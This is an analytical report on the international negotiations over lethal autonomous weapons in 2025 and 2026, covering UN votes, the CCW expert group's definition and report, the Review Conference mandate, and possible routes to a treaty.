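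### What a vote in favour meant

A state could consistently vote for all three resolutions and oppose a treaty, because the Assembly had asked for a report, then for consultations, and then for the experts to finish their work. The 164 votes therefore do not show that 164 governments supported a treaty.

Before the First Committee voted in November 2025, the United Kingdom spoke for itself and 14 other states, including Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Sweden. The United Nations' *First Committee, 24th plenary meeting* (2025), an automatic transcript, records the group's position that states should hold any negotiations "within the framework of the CCW" and leave the result open. None of the 15 voted against the resolution in December, and only two of them, Poland and Türkiye, abstained. Explaining its vote in favour, India (2025) also said that the CCW was the appropriate forum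 and that the experts' mandate left the nature of the instrument open.

Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025) lists separate votes on individual paragraphs. In the full Assembly, 138 states voted for the paragraph on "future negotiations", five voted against it and 14 abstained. Fewer states supported the paragraph than the whole resolution, partly because 20 fewer took part, but twice as many abstained.

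Governments that reject an immediate treaty also want different things. Some would accept binding rules if the CCW adopted them, while others want only guidance on existing law. SIPRI (2025) argues that states rarely explain these distinctions in the talks, so the debate can falsely appear to be a simple choice between negotiating a treaty and not doing so.

The United States made the largest change, voting for the first two resolutions and against the third, after Donald Trump had returned to the presidency. The third resolution sent the subject to the expert group, which the United States (2025) had called "the best forum for multilateral work on LAWS" two weeks before the committee vote. The United States also promoted its Draft Articles, a text endorsed by eleven states and based on existing humanitarian law.

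The United States probably changed sides for the reason it gave when opposing another resolution that autumn, on military AI in general. In its *Explanation of vote*, it promised to "reject any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI". *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that it had supported a similar resolution on military AI in 2024. It seems to have objected to the UN's growing role, since neither resolution would have bound it to anything.

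### The case against new law

Russia made the fullest case against a treaty at the same committee meeting in November 2025. It said that international humanitarian law already applies fully to autonomous weapons and does not need modernising, and that it had always opposed "artificial bans". It also rejected "abstruse or subjective imperatives, for instance, ethical ones", a position that would rule out Guterres's moral argument.

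Guterres and Spoljaric had answered the legal point in their appeal. They accepted that existing law applies, but said that without a specific agreement states can disagree about how it applies. The rule against indiscriminate attacks, for example, does not specify how long a drone may search for targets before the situation on the ground has changed too much. A treaty could set a limit. States did something similar in 1995 when they banned blinding lasers, although the general rule against causing unnecessary suffering was much older.

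The law also requires many states to check whether a new weapon would be lawful, but the 2024 report notes that no provision governs how they should do so and that they need not publish the result. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a government has applied the existing rules seriously. Russia's argument is stronger against the ban Guterres requested than against his proposal for regulation. If the ban covers only weapons that nobody could use lawfully, it would add little to existing law, whereas new limits on time, area and targets would add much more.

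Russia also objected to the resolution's mention of human rights law, which it said applies only in peacetime. The International Court of Justice had rejected that view in 1996, finding that the protection of civil and political rights does not cease in war. The dispute matters because human rights law sets stricter conditions for using force than the law of war does, and because police might use these weapons too.

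Iran, which abstained, complained that the resolution did not clearly define lethal autonomous weapons, and it had "serious concerns" about extending the subject to autonomous weapons in general. Several states had replied in the 2024 report that they did not need an exact definition to begin negotiations and could agree on one while writing the prohibitions. The countries that banned cluster munitions did this, agreeing on a definition in the final talks in 2008. But the definition would also determine which countries' existing weapons a treaty covers. Several states want to exclude missile defences, for example, because these follow fixed rules.

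Opponents also argued again that precise machines may spare civilians. Russia said such weapons could reduce "errors and miscalculations", and Israel told the Secretary-General that they "may serve both military necessity and humanitarian considerations". The Assembly accepted part of this argument in its first and third resolutions, stating that new technologies could help protect civilians in certain circumstances.

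The two-tier approach is a reasonable answer, since it would leave a precise weapon legal if an army could use it lawfully and within the limits. Only a ban on targeting people, like the one the ICRC proposes, would give up the possible benefit of a drone that could tell fighters from civilians better than soldiers can. The 2024 report also lists avoiding errors caused by an operator's "moral, religious and ethical predisposition" as a possible benefit, but supporters of human control consider that predisposition a safeguard.

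Opponents and many supporters of regulation also agreed that the talks belonged in the CCW. Several states said in the report that the CCW balances humanitarian concerns with self-defence and includes the countries with the most advanced weapons. Russia had already complained in 2023, according to the United Nations record of that year's vote, that the Assembly was undermining the expert group. In 2025 it added that the words "future negotiations" prejudged the group's result. This objection had some merit, since the group's mandate did not promise negotiations.

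But Russia opposed new rules wherever states might write them, and it could block them in Geneva, where decisions required consensus. The British group, by contrast, preferred the CCW because it wanted the experts to complete their work. Klare and Liang report that at the August 2024 session, India, Israel, Russia and the United States resisted overly restrictive language, and the group of experts agreed on very little. Brazil warned at the session that consensus "should not be an excuse" for delay and wanted to explore every avenue.

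A vote in New York could have got around a Russian veto, but the resulting treaty would not have bound Russia unless it joined. That was a serious drawback for governments worried mainly about Russian drones. A treaty without the major powers could still have been worth having for governments that hoped to stigmatise the weapons, as campaigners had done with landmines. Most states chose to keep trying in Geneva, where the experts had two sessions left.

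## The deadline year, 2026

By March 2026, Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the expert group talks in Geneva, had said that governments would realistically miss the deadline, Al-Monitor (2026) reported. States were struggling to agree even on non-binding elements.

Guterres kept calling for a treaty. In July he raised the subject at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. On 25 August, six days before the experts met for the last time, he and the ICRC's president issued a second joint statement. Two weeks later, Austria described the statement as a call to conclude negotiations "as soon as possible", according to the automatic transcript in the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

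### The experts' report of 4 September

The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September. The Dutch foreign minister announced that "128 states have reached consensus", as quoted in The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). That figure is the number of parties to the CCW, several of which were unhappy with the text.

The report contains the group's first agreed definition of these weapons. It covers any combination of weapons and other technology that can identify and select targets and then attack them "in a way that results in loss of life", with no operator stepping in. As written, the definition settles both disputes from 2025 in favour of the states that wanted a narrower one, because the weapon must be lethal and must identify targets as well as select them.

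In den Bosch then read out an interpretation that widens the definition again. According to the UN transcript of the 4 September meeting, he said that whether a system counts depends on what it can do, not on what its designers built it for. A munition built to find and attack radars would therefore probably count, because it can kill the people operating them.

The definition excludes attacks in which people choose the timing and the specific target or group of targets. In den Bosch explained that a "group" means something like a particular enemy formation that the planners have picked out. If they give the machine only a category, such as "trucks", and it selects which trucks to hit, the definition covers the weapon. The Russian drone that attacked Zaporizhzhia in July is a harder case because its operators chose the gas station, but the drone selected what to hit there. In den Bosch's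 reading would probably include it, but Russia could argue that the station was the target.

The legal scholar Aurel Sari raised another problem in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). Earlier drafts referred to "functionally integrated" components, which excluded equipment that merely helps a weapon, such as a weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The final text requires only that the components operate together. Sari doubts In den Bosch's statement that the meaning is the same, because any of dozens of sensors in a modern network might supply the data for a strike, and states might then have to review each of them as part of a weapon.

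The rest of the report deals with how armies should use these weapons. *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, summarises the main measures. Armies should keep the weapons under a responsible human command, set suitable limits on targets, duration, area and scale, and be able to switch them off where feasible. They should also guard against biased data and against operators who trust the machine too much. The report requires "control and human judgment". The United States praised these paragraphs, although in 2019 it had objected to "human control" as a stand-alone phrase.

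Türkiye and the ICRC both read the report as adding little or no new law. Türkiye said on the record that even where the report uses the word "must", it only restates duties that each state already has. Türkiye also said that the references to control set no new legal standard and do not require constant human control, and that the group's work should not become the basis for a treaty. The ICRC, which wants a treaty, complained that the experts had only confirmed general principles of humanitarian law, without agreeing on what to prohibit or restrict. Before the session, ICRC (2026) had asked for a ban on weapons that target people directly. The experts included neither that ban nor one on unpredictable weapons, although the latter had wide support.

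### What the United States and Russia removed

Some of the stronger language was cut on the last day. The *Washington Post* reported that American and Russian diplomats had forced the removal of several safeguards, including a requirement that humans review targets selected by AI, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026). Citing the *Post*, a Xinhua report by 谭 (2026), *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, adds that the two countries cut requirements that weapons work predictably and reliably and that users consider ethics. This happened in a closed meeting, with the UN cameras off and campaigners out of the room. Each country brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations could not keep up with the changes.

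The *Post* relied on three people with knowledge of the talks and on documents it had seen. Governments' public statements a week later support its account. Austria complained that "a few delegations" had made fundamental changes at the last minute, without naming them, and Panama regretted the loss of the passages on ethics and on how to apply human judgment in practice.

The American role is odd, because the Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons contains similar safeguards. But in June 2026 President Trump had ordered the Pentagon to update that directive within 90 days. American negotiators may have wanted to avoid an international text stricter than the new policy, which the government had not published by late September.

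Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) found the report incomplete but good enough to start negotiations on. Most governments that wanted a treaty agreed.

### The October vote and the rival plans

On 29 October the First Committee called on the CCW's parties to "advance to negotiations on an instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons. Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that the vote was 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions. Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against, and China abstained. The request was firmer than the one in the UN General Assembly's 2025 resolution, which mentioned only "future negotiations". But "an instrument" need not be a treaty, so a government that wanted voluntary guidelines could still vote in favour.

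Governments had three main plans to choose from when the Review Conference met in November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted to negotiate a binding protocol within a year. Elmer Schialer of Peru, who chaired the committee dealing with the subject, proposed taking two years. The United States wanted a non-binding text, arguing that governments could apply it without waiting for ratification and revise it as the technology changed. It also said that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits.

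| Plan | Intended result | Timetable | Meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven states | Binding protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
| Schialer | Binding protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 days a year |
| United States | Non-binding text | First version by the end of 2029, report to the 2031 Review Conference | 10 days a year |
| Adopted on 21 November | Instrument of undecided status | Report in 2028 | 10 days a year |

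The American argument about speed has some merit, and Guterres himself had said in Lisbon in 2018 that treaties are usually too slow to keep up with technology. But the American plan allowed three years for a first version of voluntary guidance, while the seven states wanted a draft treaty within one year.

### The Review Conference

In a video message to the conference, which opened on 16 November, Guterres asked governments to "move towards negotiating" a treaty, which they could still agree to do that week. In 2023 he had asked them to conclude one by 2026.

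Løvold (2026) reports in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* that diplomats had expected Russia to object to letting observer organisations such as the European Union speak. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day, and the parties never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure. Much of the work moved to closed meetings.

Løvold (2026) gives the fullest account of those meetings, in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. Løvold favours a treaty and relies partly on what delegates said in the corridors. A clear majority backed Schialer's two-year plan early in the week, but by Thursday evening all its main provisions were in square brackets, which mark disputed text. On Friday afternoon a new draft proposed a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain. During the night, supporters of a treaty retreated from a protocol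 to an instrument "with the presumption of a protocol", and then to one with both binding and non-binding parts.

At about two in the morning, the draft read "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". It no longer contained a commitment to a treaty. Russia reportedly still objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and its chief delegate was said to have no instructions from Moscow allowing any negotiations. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" was gone. The conference ended some time after four on Saturday 21 November.

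The final document does not name the states that objected. A Reuters story, published in The News International as *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), also blamed Russia for the weaker outcome and listed the United States and Israel among the opponents of binding rules. Russia's part in the last changes is therefore fairly well established. Løvold also blames the United States for weakening the text earlier in the week, but he does not say which words it opposed.

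Under the mandate, the expert group must "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" without prejudging its nature. The instrument is to set out how humanitarian law applies to these weapons and how states should implement that law. The group will also consider whether the law needs codifying or developing. In its 2028 report, the group must recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether to adopt it as a binding protocol. The first session runs from 1 to 5 March 2027 and the second from 30 August to 3 September.

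Russia's success in the dispute over the verb may matter less than it seems. In 2019 Russia sponsored the General Assembly resolution that set up a committee "to elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the Assembly adopted that treaty in 2024. The important difference is that the cybercrime committee had to produce a convention, whereas the weapons experts could meet for two years and recommend a set of guidelines.

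### Progress or failure

Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided over the conference, called the result a significant achievement after more than ten years of talks. A diplomat from a country that supports new law told Reuters that it was "disappointing but could have been much worse". Both views were reasonable. Under the previous mandate, the experts had to produce only "a set of elements of an instrument" (UN, 2025), and they must now write the instrument itself. The parties also endorsed the elements agreed in September, so the group need not start again.

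The ICRC called the outcome a missed opportunity, but thought the large majority in favour of negotiations sent a strong signal. Nicole van Rooijen of Stop Killer Robots said the delay "puts civilians and humanity at risk". Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, called the outcome "an empty agreement".

Before the conference, Stop Killer Robots had urged states to reject any mandate that did not aim at a protocol. Decisions required consensus, so Austria or Brazil could have vetoed such a mandate just as Russia could. But the old mandate was ending, and a refusal would have left the CCW with no talks on the subject. Evidently, supporters of a treaty either thought a weak mandate was better than none or were not ready to take the talks elsewhere.

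The critics are right on the question Guterres cared about most, because the mandate does not commit anyone to a treaty. The states that opposed one in 2026 can do so again in 2028. Even if they change their minds, a protocol would take time to take effect. The protocol on blinding lasers was adopted in October 1995 and entered into force in July 1998. At that pace, a protocol adopted at the end of 2028 would bind its first members in the autumn of 2031, more than five years after the first well-documented attack by an AI weapon that chose its own target.

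The protocol banning blinding lasers is also the best argument for patience, because it passed by consensus and has 111 parties, including China, Russia and the United States. However, no army depended on blinding lasers when it passed, while Russia and Ukraine are now building drones that can work without a pilot.

### Ways round consensus

On 24 November, three days after the conference, Guterres spoke about autonomous weapons in the Security Council. The Council cannot bypass the deadlock because Russia and the United States have vetoes there too. States that want a treaty have three other options.

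**A conference under Article 8.** Any party to the CCW can propose a new protocol on a kind of weapon that the existing ones do not cover. If a majority of the parties agree, currently 65 of 128, the depositary must call a conference and invite every state. The depositary is the Secretary-General, so Guterres's successor, who takes office on 1 January 2027, would have a clerical role in starting the negotiations Guterres asked for. The successor could not call the conference without that majority, or refuse to call it once the majority had agreed. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) reminded governments of this option in case consensus failed, and Panama raised it at the preparatory meeting in September.

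Midway through the Review Conference, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one. That count may overstate the available votes, because a state that is open to a protocol may not be willing to force a conference on Russia and the United States. France said in September that it could accept a mandate to negotiate, but would work for one that everyone could support.

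Sixty-five states would also be enough only to call the conference, not to adopt a protocol. Under Article 8, the conference adopts a protocol "in the same manner as this Convention", which states adopted by consensus in 1980. Russia would surely argue that it therefore keeps its veto. Supporters could reply that Article 8 does not mention consensus, that a conference sets its own rules, and that the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties makes a two-thirds majority the usual rule for treaty conferences. Nobody has tested the point, and the delegates would probably have to settle it before they discussed weapons. Disputes over procedure can take up a lot of time, as Russia showed in November.

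The General Assembly could vote to open negotiations, as it did on nuclear weapons in 2016, and let the conference decide by a two-thirds majority. The 163 votes in October do not show that the Assembly would do this, because the resolution sent the matter to the CCW. Some governments that want a treaty also want to keep it there. South Africa called for a negotiating mandate in September but warned against moving the talks outside the convention. South Korea and India also opposed splitting the talks between forums. An Article 8 conference would avoid most of that objection, since any protocol it adopted would belong to the CCW.

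Governments dissatisfied with the CCW have twice negotiated a treaty outside it. In May 1996 its parties tightened their rules on landmines but did not ban them. That October Canada invited other governments to return to Ottawa within 14 months to sign a ban, and 122 states did so in December 1997. The negotiators could decide by a two-thirds vote. The United States asked for an exception for mines in Korea, failed to get it and did not join.

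The ban on cluster munitions came about in a similar way. In November 2006 the CCW's Third Review Conference would not agree to negotiate a ban, and Norway announced its own talks. In May 2008, 107 states adopted a convention in Dublin. Both processes needed a government willing to host the talks, pay for much of the work and annoy its allies. Austria has led the resolutions in New York and might take on that role, but no state had publicly done so by the end of the 2026 Review Conference.

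### What a treaty without the main military powers could do

日本時事新聞 raises the obvious objection that Japan would accept limits under such a treaty while China, North Korea and Russia accepted none. Ukraine could raise the same objection more urgently.

The landmine treaty had some influence on states that never joined. The open trade in anti-personnel mines almost ended, and the United States stopped using them in most places for many years. But that influence weakened as the threat of war grew. The United States sent cluster munitions to Ukraine in 2023 and anti-personnel mines in 2024. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have since left the landmine treaty because of the threat from Russia. Four of those five also abstained on the 2024 resolution on autonomous weapons, so they are unlikely to be among the first to join a new ban.

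Autonomous weapons would also be harder to stigmatise than mines. A mine is easy to recognise, and a country can destroy its stockpile in front of inspectors. A remotely piloted drone and an autonomous one may look identical, and an army can turn one into the other by changing the software. The computer in the Zaporizhzhia drone was an ordinary commercial product, so a ban on exporting autonomous weapons would not have stopped Russia from obtaining it.

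A smaller treaty could still change how its own members behave. They would have to agree on limits on time, area and targets, which the CCW's experts have not managed to do, and write them into their military rules. Manufacturers in those countries would have to design weapons to meet those limits, and members fighting alongside the United States would have to ask how American weapons choose their targets. The treaty could also ban weapons that target people, at least among countries that do not expect to need them. It would make little difference to civilians in Zaporizhzhia unless Russia joined.
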